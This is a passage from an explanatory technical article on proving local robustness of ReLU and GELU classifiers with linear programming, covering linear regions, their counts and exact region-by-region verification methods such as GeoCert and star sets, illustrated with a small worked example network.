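# Polytopes and linear programming for verifying the local robustness of ReLU and GELU networks

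## What is being proved when a classification is verified around one input?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tested. One widely studied statement is local robustness, which means that a classifier assigns the same class to every input close to a given one. Concern about it dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could change a network's prediction and named such altered images "adversarial examples". For networks built from two common kinds of neuron, ReLU and GELU, one can try to prove local robustness with linear programming, which means minimising a linear function over a polytope, a region with flat sides.

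### The network

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the vector z that the previous layer produced (the first layer takes the input x itself) and computes

a = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, the biases. Training sets both. The layer then applies an activation function to each entry of a separately, and the results form the z for the next layer. An entry of a is a neuron's pre-activation. The last layer usually has no activation function; its entries are the logits, one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

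Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that without activation functions, the whole network would be a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Verification would then be trivial, so all the difficulty comes from the activation functions.

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A ReLU neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive, and passes it along unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, who define it as

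GELU(a) = aΦ(a),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most a. They reached the formula by averaging over a random gate that lets a through with probability Φ(a) and outputs zero the rest of the time. So GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(−1) about −0.16, where ReLU gives 1 and 0. Far from zero the two functions nearly coincide. Near zero they differ in a way that matters a good deal for verification: ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at a corner, whereas no stretch of GELU is straight, and it even dips below zero (to about −0.17, near a = −0.75) before it rises. GELU is no curiosity. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes it as widely adopted, and the language model BERT uses it.

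A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.2

a₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.2

z₁ = ReLU(a₁), z₂ = ReLU(a₂)

m = 1.4 − z₁ − z₂

Here m is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class. At the input of interest, (0, 0), both pre-activations are 0.2, so both neurons are on and m = 1.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1. With GELU instead of ReLU, m would be about 1.17 there.

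### The statement

The margin m is the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. A network with ten classes has nine margins at each input, and the prediction holds exactly as long as all nine stay positive.

"Close to a given input" usually means inside the ε-ball, the set of all inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of the given input by at most ε. This set is also called the ℓ∞ ball, although it is shaped like a box. In the running example, it is a square with sides of length 2ε centered on the origin. For an image, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. Other norms give other shapes, such as a disc or a diamond, but the box is convenient because linear inequalities describe it exactly.

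Local robustness then says that the smallest margin over the ball is positive, for every rival class. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, write it as

min over x in the ε-ball of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) > 0, for every class j ≠ y,

where f_y is the logit of class y. In this form the question is an optimisation problem, or rather one problem per rival, and Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set it up in the same way. They also draw the consequence on which most practical methods depend. Nobody needs the exact minimum. Any number that provably lies below the minimum will do, provided that this number is itself above zero.

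The statement being proved covers one network, one input and one ε. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that a typical task in this annual competition for verification software consists of a digit classifier, a single image, a value of ε and a time limit. A proof for that image does not show whether the classifier is robust around other images.

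Papers differ on which class y should be. Li and colleagues use the true label. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the class the network predicts at the centre, as does the definition of the margin above. The two choices differ only when the network misclassifies the centre, in which case a proof of robustness under the second choice shows that the network is wrong across the entire ball.

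A robust prediction can also be right at the centre of the ball and wrong elsewhere in it, because the correct answer may change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was proved to give the original image's correct class throughout the ball for 87% of test images at ε = 0.4. They then altered digits within that ball so that people would read them as a different digit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. These results don't contradict the proofs, which guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same even if the correct answer changes.

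The size of ε matters. The hand-made changes led people to switch their label for 26% of the images at ε = 0.3 and for 88% at ε = 0.4. Before verification begins, whoever picks ε judges whether every input in the ball deserves the same label for the task.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

One way to test robustness with little computation is to search for a counterexample, an input in the ball with a margin of zero or less. Running the network on a single counterexample and reading off the scores is enough to show that the network is not robust in that ball. A search that finds none is inconclusive, because it checks only finitely many of the ball's infinitely many points.

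In the running example with ε = 0.6, testing only the centre and the midpoints of three sides of the square would miss a negative margin at the midpoint of the fourth. The margins at the centre, (−0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6) are 1, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.6. At (0.6, 0), both pre-activations equal 0.8 and the margin is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2.

A better search would have found that point at once, because the margin at the centre falls fastest in exactly that direction. But better searches can also miss counterexamples. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks so that each misclassified ten chosen points, one in each of ten balls, while a second training objective removed the counterexamples that attacks could find elsewhere. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which moves an input step by step towards a wrong answer and pulls it back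 whenever it leaves the ball, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They also ran AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The attacks found no counterexample in 206 of the 260 balls, although every ball contained one.

The pockets of misclassified input were tiny. On two of the networks, the researchers estimated the distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input. It averaged 0.00026 in balls of radius 0.5 on one network and 0.00073 in balls of radius 0.2 on the other. The experiment shows that a counterexample can exist even when a very thorough attack fails to find one, but because these networks are artificial, it does not show how often ordinary training leaves such pockets.

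Unlike an attack, a verifier can prove robustness. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a verifier three possible outputs: robustness proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verifiers as bounding the true number of robust test images from above and below. The number of images on which an attack fails is at least the true number, and the number with a proof is at most the true number.

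The two most important properties of a verifier are soundness and completeness. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound but useless. The effort therefore goes into proving as much as possible while remaining sound.

Szász and colleagues use "complete" in a weaker sense, calling a method complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. By that standard, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because there are none to find around a robust input. The 206 balls show why such an attack is not sound.

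Except in purpose-built tests, the right answer is generally not known in advance, so when two programs in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the one that reports a counterexample. That program must produce the counterexample for the organisers to check. A program loses 150 points for an incorrect result and gains 10 for a correct one.

### Linear programs and polytopes

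A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest (or largest) value of a linear function among the points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. With two variables, each inequality keeps the points on one side of a straight line. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.6 and 0.6, the points form a square, and adding the inequality x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 ≥ 0 cuts off its lower left corner and leaves a pentagon. This pentagon is a polytope, a bounded set of points defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

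We can now minimise x₁ + 2x₂ over the pentagon. The points where this function has a given value form a straight line, and lowering the value moves the line across the pentagon without changing its slope. The last point of the pentagon it touches is the corner (0.4, −0.6), where the function equals −0.8. With any number of variables, a linear function over a polytope always reaches its minimum at a corner, though it may reach it at other points too. Solvers use this fact and can handle problems with many thousands of variables without listing every corner.

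Polytopes are also convex: the straight segment between any two points of a polytope stays inside it. Convexity makes linear programs tractable, but neural networks lack this property. The margin in the running example is not a linear function of x₁ and x₂, because it bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Using linear programming therefore requires finding flat-sided sets on which the problem becomes linear. There is more than one way to do this, so the literature uses the word "polytope" for several different objects.

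A **linear region** of a ReLU network is the set of all inputs at which the same neurons are on (they share an activation pattern). A ReLU network has many linear regions and is a single affine function on each. In the running example, the two x₂ terms cancel on the part of the ball where both neurons are on, so the margin there is 1 − 2x₁. Huchette and colleagues call linear regions polyhedra because they may be unbounded, but the intersection of a region with the ε-ball is bounded and is therefore a polytope. GELU networks have no linear regions.

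**The graph of the network** lies in a space with one coordinate for each input and one for each neuron's value. It contains every input together with the neuron values that input produces, so for the running example its points have the form (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂). Over the ε-ball, the graph of a ReLU network is a union of polytopes, one above each linear region, but the union is not itself a polytope. For example, a single ReLU neuron maps pre-activation −1 to output 0 and pre-activation 1 to output 1, but the midpoint of those two points, pre-activation 0 with output 0.5, is not on the graph because ReLU maps 0 to 0. The graph of a GELU network is curved and is not a finite union of polytopes. Keeping only the output coordinates of the graph gives the set of all final-layer values that inputs in the ball can reach, which Wong and Kolter (2017) call the "adversarial polytope" in *Provable defenses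 against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. For a ReLU network, this set is also generally a union of polytopes rather than a single one.

**The relaxation polytope** encloses the entire graph over the ball. We build it by replacing each activation function, whether ReLU or GELU, with an envelope of straight lines above and below it. The polytope also contains points that correspond to no input, such as one where a neuron has pre-activation 0 and output 0.5. If the margin is positive everywhere on the polytope, it is positive on the graph inside, so the prediction is stable. If the margin is zero or negative at some point, the network may be unable to reach that point.

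## How does a ReLU network divide its inputs into linear regions?

A ReLU neuron multiplies its pre-activation by 1 when it is on and by 0 when it is off. Once we fix an activation pattern, we can therefore replace the ReLU step in each layer with multiplication by a diagonal matrix D, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Take a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and biases b₁, b₂, b₃. The first hidden layer outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁). The pre-activations of the second are

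W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and the logits are

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The product multiplying x is a single matrix and the bracketed term is a single vector, so the network is one affine function on all inputs with the same activation pattern.

The pattern also determines where this function applies, because each neuron is active exactly when its pre-activation is positive. With the D matrices fixed, every pre-activation is affine in x, so a network with N hidden neurons gives N linear inequalities. The inputs that satisfy all of them form the linear region.

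D₁ depends on x, but we can fix it before choosing x without circular reasoning. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show this in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* by going through the layers one at a time. The inequalities for the first layer contain no D, so any x that satisfies them gives the first layer's neurons the on and off states in the pattern. D₁ then produces the first layer's actual outputs, so the second layer's expressions equal its actual pre-activations, and the same argument applies to each later layer. We can therefore write the inequalities for any pattern of on and off states, and if no input satisfies them, that pattern never occurs.

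In the running example, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both biases are 0.2, and the margin subtracts both outputs from 1.4. With neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, D₁ removes the second row, leaving m = 1.4 − (x₁ + x₂ + 0.2) = 1.2 − x₁ − x₂. The other three patterns work the same way:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inequalities | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 > 0 and x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 > 0 | 1 − 2x₁ |
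| on | off | x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 > 0 and x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0 | 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 > 0 | 1.2 − x₁ + x₂ |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0 | 1.4 |

The two boundary lines cross at right angles at (−0.2, 0) and cut the plane into four wedges. Both neurons are on in the right-hand wedge, which contains the origin, and both are off in the left-hand wedge. The margin formulas for neighbouring wedges are equal on their shared boundary. For instance, on the line x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 = 0, substituting x₂ = x₁ + 0.2 turns 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ into 1 − 2x₁. We can therefore replace each > with ≥, as linear programming requires, and each affine formula still holds throughout its region.

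### Straight and bent boundaries

A neuron in the first hidden layer has the same weights at every input point, so it switches along a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. The pre-activation of a neuron in a later layer depends on D₁, which changes whenever a first-layer neuron switches. The later neuron's boundary is flat within each region that the earlier layers create, but it can change direction where it crosses into another region.

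We can see this by adding a third neuron to the running example, in a second hidden layer, with m as its pre-activation. The neuron switches where m = 0. In the right-hand wedge, this boundary is the vertical segment from (0.5, −0.7) to (0.5, 0.7). It continues up and to the left along x₁ + x₂ = 1.2 in the upper wedge, and down and to the left along x₁ − x₂ = 1.2 in the lower wedge. It never enters the left-hand wedge, where m is 1.4 throughout. The new neuron splits three of the four regions, making seven in total. The bent line is also the decision boundary of the original network.

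Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a neuron's boundary a bent hyperplane and prove that, for almost all weights, it bends only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. A bent hyperplane can also form a closed loop. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, show a network whose three first-layer neurons divide the input plane into seven regions, one of them a triangle in the middle. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron forms a ring of six straight segments around that triangle and splits each of the six outer regions in two, making 13 regions in all.

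Each region is convex, even though the boundaries can bend, because it is the set of solutions to a list of linear inequalities. The graph of the network is usually a union of polytopes. Within one region, every neuron's value is an affine function of the input, so the graph over that region is a flat copy of it, tilted in a higher-dimensional space. These flat pieces meet at an angle at the boundaries. The graph over a ball can be a single polytope only if every neuron's value is affine across the whole ball, which is not the case if any neuron switches between active and inactive inside it.

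### What counts as a region

Stargalla and colleagues analyse a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. For one of its activation patterns, the six inequalities reduce to x₂ > x₁ > 0, since the other four follow from these two or hold everywhere (one of them is 0 ≤ 0). Of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, seven occur, five on areas of the plane and two only on half-lines. The network computes only three different affine functions on the five areas, because three neighbouring areas share one. Merging those three areas produces a region that is not convex.

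This network therefore has seven, five or three regions, depending on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. Counting activation patterns always gives the largest number, and counting distinct affine functions always gives the smallest. We have been defining a region by its shared activation pattern, which can split one affine piece into several but guarantees that every region is convex.

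### The largest possible number

With one hidden layer, the regions are the cells into which hyperplanes cut the input space. Suppose we draw lines in a plane one at a time, with no two parallel and no three through the same point. The k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier ones, which cut it into k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So n lines make 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form, which goes back to a theorem that Zaslavsky published in 1975. With n₀ inputs and n₁ hidden neurons, the maximum is

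C(n₁, 0) + C(n₁, 1) + … + C(n₁, n₀),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. A network reaches it exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that they have no coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point. For the running example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the table.

Random weights put the hyperplanes in general position with probability 1, so a network with one hidden layer usually has the maximum number of regions. If there are no more neurons than inputs, the sum equals 2 to the power n₁, and every possible pattern occurs. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons on 28 × 28 pixel images therefore normally has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 10³⁰.

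Depth can raise the maximum number of regions further for the same number of neurons. With two inputs and eight neurons, one hidden layer of eight has at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 regions, whereas two layers of four can produce 44, according to *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013). Montúfar and colleagues explain the advantage as folding. If the four first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), adding them in pairs gives |x₁| and |x₂|. This folds the plane along both axes, so that all four quadrants lie on top of one another. The four second-layer neurons can then divide the folded plane along four lines into 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 pieces. Each piece appears in all four quadrants of the original plane, which gives 4 × 11 = 44 regions.

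A wider layer can make more folds. In the construction by Montúfar and colleagues, a layer of n neurons divides each of the n₀ input coordinates into ⌊n/n₀⌋ strips and folds them onto one another, so ⌊n/n₀⌋^n₀ pieces of the input space map to the same output region. The next layer folds that region again, and the total number of pieces is the product of the numbers from each layer.

A network with N hidden neurons can have at most 2 to the power N patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) cites a sharper bound, the product of the one-layer maxima of all the layers. If an earlier layer is narrower than the input, its width replaces n₀. For four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, folding can produce about 4 × 10¹⁰ regions, and this sharper bound is about 4 × 10¹³.

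### How many regions trained networks have

Gaines and Bi trained networks of this shape, among others, and counted all their regions. The training data were points from three bell-shaped clusters in up to five dimensions, and the networks had one to four hidden layers of 4, 8 or 16 neurons. To count the regions, they ran one input through a trained network, noted the pattern and wrote down the inequalities of its region. They solved a linear program for each inequality to find out whether it forms part of the region's boundary or is redundant. Crossing the boundary given by an inequality leads to a neighbouring region, whose pattern differs only in that inequality's neuron. They repeated the procedure in each new region until they found no more.

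The second column below shows their average counts for four inputs and layers of 16 neurons. The other two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Hidden layers | Regions after training | One hidden layer with as many neurons | Possible by folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | about 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |

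Depth can multiply the number of linear regions, but it had almost no such effect in the networks trained on these tasks. They had about as many regions as a single-layer network with the same total number of neurons, and narrow networks had fewer. Four layers of 4 neurons averaged 448 regions, compared with 2,517 for one layer of 16.

Hanin and Rolnick predicted this in 2019. They proved that, for random weights and biases, the expected number of regions per unit volume of input space is at most (TN)^n₀ / n₀!, where N is the number of neurons and T is a constant that depends on how large the network's gradients are and how concentrated its biases are. Depth does not appear in the formula. They also argued, without a full proof, that the average number of regions over the whole input space is about N^n₀ / n₀!. For 64 neurons and four inputs, this estimate gives about 699,000, close to the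 count in the last row of the table.

They argue that many regions require individual neurons to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. Each second-layer neuron in the folding example does this because its boundary reappears in every quadrant. The neuron's pre-activation must cross zero repeatedly, which requires either very large gradients or weights that fit together precisely. Random weights rarely have either property, and gradient descent does not seem to find such weights easily.

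The theorem covers trained networks only if T stays moderate during training, which is not guaranteed, so Hanin and Rolnick tested it. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The number began near N²/2, dipped slightly, and recovered over 20 epochs. They then trained networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. A network with 96 neurons started near the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions and gained some as it memorised more, but the total never exceeded a small multiple of that number. These experiments used two-dimensional slices or two-dimensional inputs. The complete counts by Gaines and Bi extend the result to five dimensions, though only for networks with at most 64 neurons.

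### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi also proved that in a fully connected ReLU network with n₀ inputs, a region has at most 2n₀ neighbours on average, regardless of width and depth, except for a negligible set of weights. A grid of squares is similar, since each square has four sides however fine the grid is. In the running example, every wedge has two neighbours, below the limit of four for two inputs. The largest trained networks averaged 7.85 neighbours for four inputs and 9.80 for five, close to the limits of 8 and 10.

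Most of a region's N inequalities are therefore redundant once the network has many more neurons than inputs. Fan and colleagues estimated how many are not redundant in a modified LeNet-5, a convolutional network for MNIST with 26,796 inequalities per region. From each of 200 random images, they shot rays in random directions and recorded the first boundary each ray hit, until 1,000 further attempts found no new boundary. They found an average of 1,677 faces per region, which is an undercount because rays seldom hit very small faces. This average is slightly above 2 × 784 = 1,568, but it does not contradict the theorem. The theorem does not cover convolutional layers, and it weights all regions equally, whereas a random image is more likely to land in a large region.

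The regions that matter most in practice may be less typical. In networks that Gaines and Bi studied, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs and California house prices, the regions containing training data tended to have more than 2n₀ neighbours. They do not yet know why. For the two image sets, they analysed only the last layers, whose input is a hidden representation with 5 or 10 dimensions. They could list every region only for MNIST, and stopped the other two searches at 8 million regions.

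### Why nobody counts them all

There is probably no efficient general method for counting regions exactly. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known or expected. Their result is consistent with the formula for general position, because the hyperplanes in their hard cases are not in general position. In one kind of hard case, each neuron computes the ReLU of a difference between two inputs, so all the hyperplanes pass through the origin.

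Deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one affine piece is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula in n variables into a network with n inputs. The network's output rises above zero only in small boxes around the points that correspond to satisfying assignments, and is zero everywhere else. The network therefore has more than one affine piece exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The same question is trivial for activation patterns, since there are at least two whenever a first-layer neuron responds to the input. With three or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of affine pieces to within an exponential factor is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs do not resemble trained ones. Still, the only complete region counts described above for deep trained networks come from visiting the regions one by one.

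### The regions near one input

A robustness proof concerns only the regions that meet the ε-ball, which may be few. At the origin of the running example, both pre-activations are 0.2, and moving each input by at most ε changes each pre-activation by at most 2ε. When ε is below 0.1, neither neuron can switch, so the ball lies inside the right-hand wedge. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the ball reaches three regions because its left-hand corners extend into the upper and lower wedges. Beyond 0.2, it also reaches the left-hand wedge, so the ball with ε = 0.6 meets all four regions.

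If k neurons switch somewhere in the ball, it meets at most 2^k regions, however many the network has elsewhere. But k can be large even for a small ε when there are many inputs. A first-layer pre-activation can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and for a 28 × 28 image that sum has 784 terms. The theorem by Hanin and Rolnick is of little help at this scale because it applies only to cubes above a certain size. Its bound shrinks towards zero with the cube's volume, so it can't hold for the smallest cubes, which still meet at least one region.

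### Why GELU has no linear regions

In a GELU network we can still write a layer's output as D(Wx + b), but the diagonal entries of D are Φ(a), the probabilities from the definition of GELU. These entries can take any value between 0 and 1 and change whenever a changes, so the inputs don't divide into regions that each have a fixed D, as they do in a ReLU network.

The second derivative of GELU is φ(a)(2 − a²), where φ is the standard normal density. It is zero only at a = √2 and a = −√2, so GELU is not straight on any interval. Curved neurons can still cancel each other out, as in GELU(a) − GELU(−a) = a. But GELU is analytic, and so is any network built from it, so the network's values on a small open region of inputs determine its values everywhere. If a GELU network is affine on any such region, it is therefore affine on the whole input space.

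The GELU version of the running example is not piecewise linear. Along the line x₂ = 0, its margin is 1.4 − 2·GELU(x₁ + 0.2), which is curved, and no affine formula gives the margin exactly on any region of the plane. Gaines and Bi note that their results could extend to other piecewise linear activation functions but have no immediate implications for curved ones.

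## How can robustness be decided exactly, region by region?

A ReLU network has a single affine margin on each linear region, so we can find the smallest margin over the ε-ball by minimising over one region at a time. Suppose the margin in some region is g·x + h, where g and h come from multiplying out the matrices for that activation pattern, and let p be the input at the centre of the ball. The smallest margin on the part of the ball inside the region is the solution of a linear program:

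minimise g·x + h

subject to the region's N inequalities, one per hidden neuron,

and pᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ pᵢ + ε for every input coordinate i.

If no point satisfies all the constraints, the region does not meet the ball. A network with ten classes needs nine such programs per region, which differ only in g and h. If every minimum in every region is positive, the prediction is stable. If a minimum is zero or negative, the point that attains it is a counterexample. Finitely many regions cover the ball, so in exact arithmetic this procedure is sound and complete.

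In the running example with ε = 0.4, the ball meets all four regions. Take the one where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Its margin is 1.2 − x₁ − x₂, so we want x₁ + x₂ to be as large as possible. The ball limits x₂ to 0.4, and the region's inequality x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0 then limits x₁ to 0.2, which gives a minimum of 0.6. The four programs have these solutions:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Margin | Smallest value in the ball | Where |
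|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 − 2x₁ | 0.2 | the side x₁ = 0.4 |
| on | off | 1.2 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| off | on | 1.2 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.6 | (0.2, −0.4) |
| off | off | 1.4 | 1.4 | everywhere |

The smallest margin is 0.2, so the prediction is stable. If we keep ε as a variable, the minimum margin is 1 − 2ε in the first region, 1.4 − 2ε in the next two (once the ball reaches them) and 1.4 in the last. As ε grows, 1 − 2ε reaches zero first, at ε = 0.5. The prediction is therefore stable for every ε below 0.5, and 0.5 is the exact robust radius, the distance from the input to the nearest point where the margin is no longer positive.

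### Why the input's own region is not enough

The smallest margin in this example is in the region that contains the input, so the first program alone would have given the right answer, but this is not always the case. Suppose the input is (−0.3, 0) instead, where both neurons are off, and ε is 0.9. The margin is 1.4 throughout the input's region, but the ball also contains (0.6, 0), where the margin is −0.2.

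A linear program for one region covers the whole ball only if the ball stays inside that region. The ℓ∞ distance from p to a hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is |w·p + b| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights w. For both neurons in the running example, with the input back at the origin, this distance is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the input's own region certifies only a fifth of the true radius. Certifying a larger radius requires searching other regions, and the exact methods differ mainly in how they organise that search.

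### Walking from region to region

Gaines and Bi counted regions by moving from each one to its neighbours. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Xu, Vaughan and colleagues use the same kind of traversal for verification, but only within the ball. Their algorithm starts in the input's region, flips one inequality at a time, and solves a linear program to check whether any point in the ball satisfies the resulting inequalities. It records every pattern it has tried so that it never tests one twice.

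When the ball is small, most neurons cannot switch inside it, so Xu and colleagues first find the hyperplanes that cut through the ball and flip only those. If a network with one hidden layer has t such hyperplanes, the search tests at most 2^t patterns instead of 2^N. In deeper networks, switching an early neuron changes the inequalities of all later layers, so flipping a single inequality no longer leads to the neighbouring region. The algorithm therefore moves between the regions that the first layer creates, walks through the pieces that the second layer creates inside each of them, and continues in the same way through the later layers.

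The walk can stop at the first region with a margin of zero or less, but to prove robustness it must visit every region that meets the ball. Xu and colleagues ran it on the ACAS Xu networks, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and on an MNIST classifier. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, while the MNIST classifier has 784 inputs but only 60 hidden neurons. With ε = 0.01, they found counterexamples for 11 of 50 MNIST test images. With ε = 0.05, many images had a counterexample in their own region, but for some others the walk went through more than 10,000 regions before it found one.

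### Growing a ball until it meets the decision boundary

So far ε has been fixed in advance. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduces GeoCert, an algorithm that computes the robust radius itself. GeoCert keeps a list of the facets (flat sides) of the regions it has visited, sorted by distance from the input. Where the decision boundary crosses a region, that piece of the boundary also counts as a facet. At each step, GeoCert removes the nearest facet from the list. If the facet belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the exact robust radius. Otherwise, GeoCert crosses it and adds the facets of the region behind it to the list. Computing the distance to a facet takes a linear program for ℓ∞ distance or a quadratic program for Euclidean distance.

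In the running example, the list starts with three facets: the two sides of the right-hand wedge, each at distance 0.1, and the decision boundary x₁ = 0.5, at distance 0.5. GeoCert crosses the first two into the upper and lower wedges. It then adds to the list those wedges' borders with the left-hand wedge, at distance 0.2, and further pieces of the decision boundary, at distance 0.7. After it processes the facets at 0.2, the nearest one left is the decision boundary at 0.5.

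The distance of the latest facet removed is always a lower bound on the radius, because the algorithm has already explored everything closer. Stopping the program early therefore still gives a proof for a smaller ball. In this example, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.5.

The method relies on a proof by Jordan and colleagues that whenever two regions touch, they meet in a face that belongs to both. The boundary of a union of such regions therefore has no more flat pieces than the regions have sides in total. For polytopes that overlap or touch in arbitrary ways, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

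GeoCert can also skip regions using a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin at some point is m and can fall by at most L per unit of distance, the decision boundary is at least m/L away from that point. GeoCert adds this amount to each facet's distance before sorting, which moves facets with large margins down the list. In the running example, L = 2. The sides of the first wedge then score 0.7 instead of 0.1, while the decision boundary still scores 0.5, so GeoCert finishes in the first region and skips the other three.

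Jordan and colleagues timed GeoCert on two networks with 40 and 70 hidden neurons that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. For the ℓ∞ ball, it took 4.0 and 1.3 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 seconds for mixed-integer programming (described below). On a 60-neuron network, neither method finished within the limit of five minutes per image, but GeoCert proved larger radii on every image, for example 2.25 against 2.0 in Euclidean distance. Part of this difference comes from the coarse steps in the mixed-integer test, because they ran that solver only at the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

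### Splitting the ball layer by layer

Both of these searches begin at the input and move outwards. We can instead push the whole ball through the network and cut it wherever a neuron switches. This requires a way of describing a polytope that survives each layer. The verifier NNV uses star sets, which Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, define as all points of the form

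c + α₁b₁ + … + αₘbₘ, where the numbers α satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

Here c is a centre and the b's are directions. An affine layer multiplies c and the b's by the weight matrix and adds the bias to c. The inequalities on α do not change, so this step is exact and needs no linear program.

For the running example with ε = 0.4, we start with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both α's between −0.4 and 0.4. The first layer moves the centre to (0.2, 0.2) and turns the directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a₁ = 0.2 + α₁ + α₂. Because a₁ can be positive or negative, an exact method splits the star in two. One copy gains the inequality 0.2 + α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other gains the opposite inequality, and its first coordinate becomes zero. Splitting both copies at neuron 2 produces four stars, and minimising the margin over each gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.6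 and 1.4. The α's are the original input coordinates, so these are the same four linear programs as before.

In a deep network, this approach saves some repeated work, because regions that differ only in their later layers share all the earlier steps. Xu and colleagues object that the analysis can't start until the whole ball has gone through every layer. A program can reduce this delay by taking one star to the output before returning to the others, then stopping if it finds a star that contains a counterexample. The number of stars can still double at every neuron that switches. Tumlin and colleagues avoid the doubling with an approximate version that encloses each ReLU with linear inequalities and keeps a single star, but this version is not complete. They applied it to networks that model power grids with up to 118 nodes.

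### One program with on/off variables

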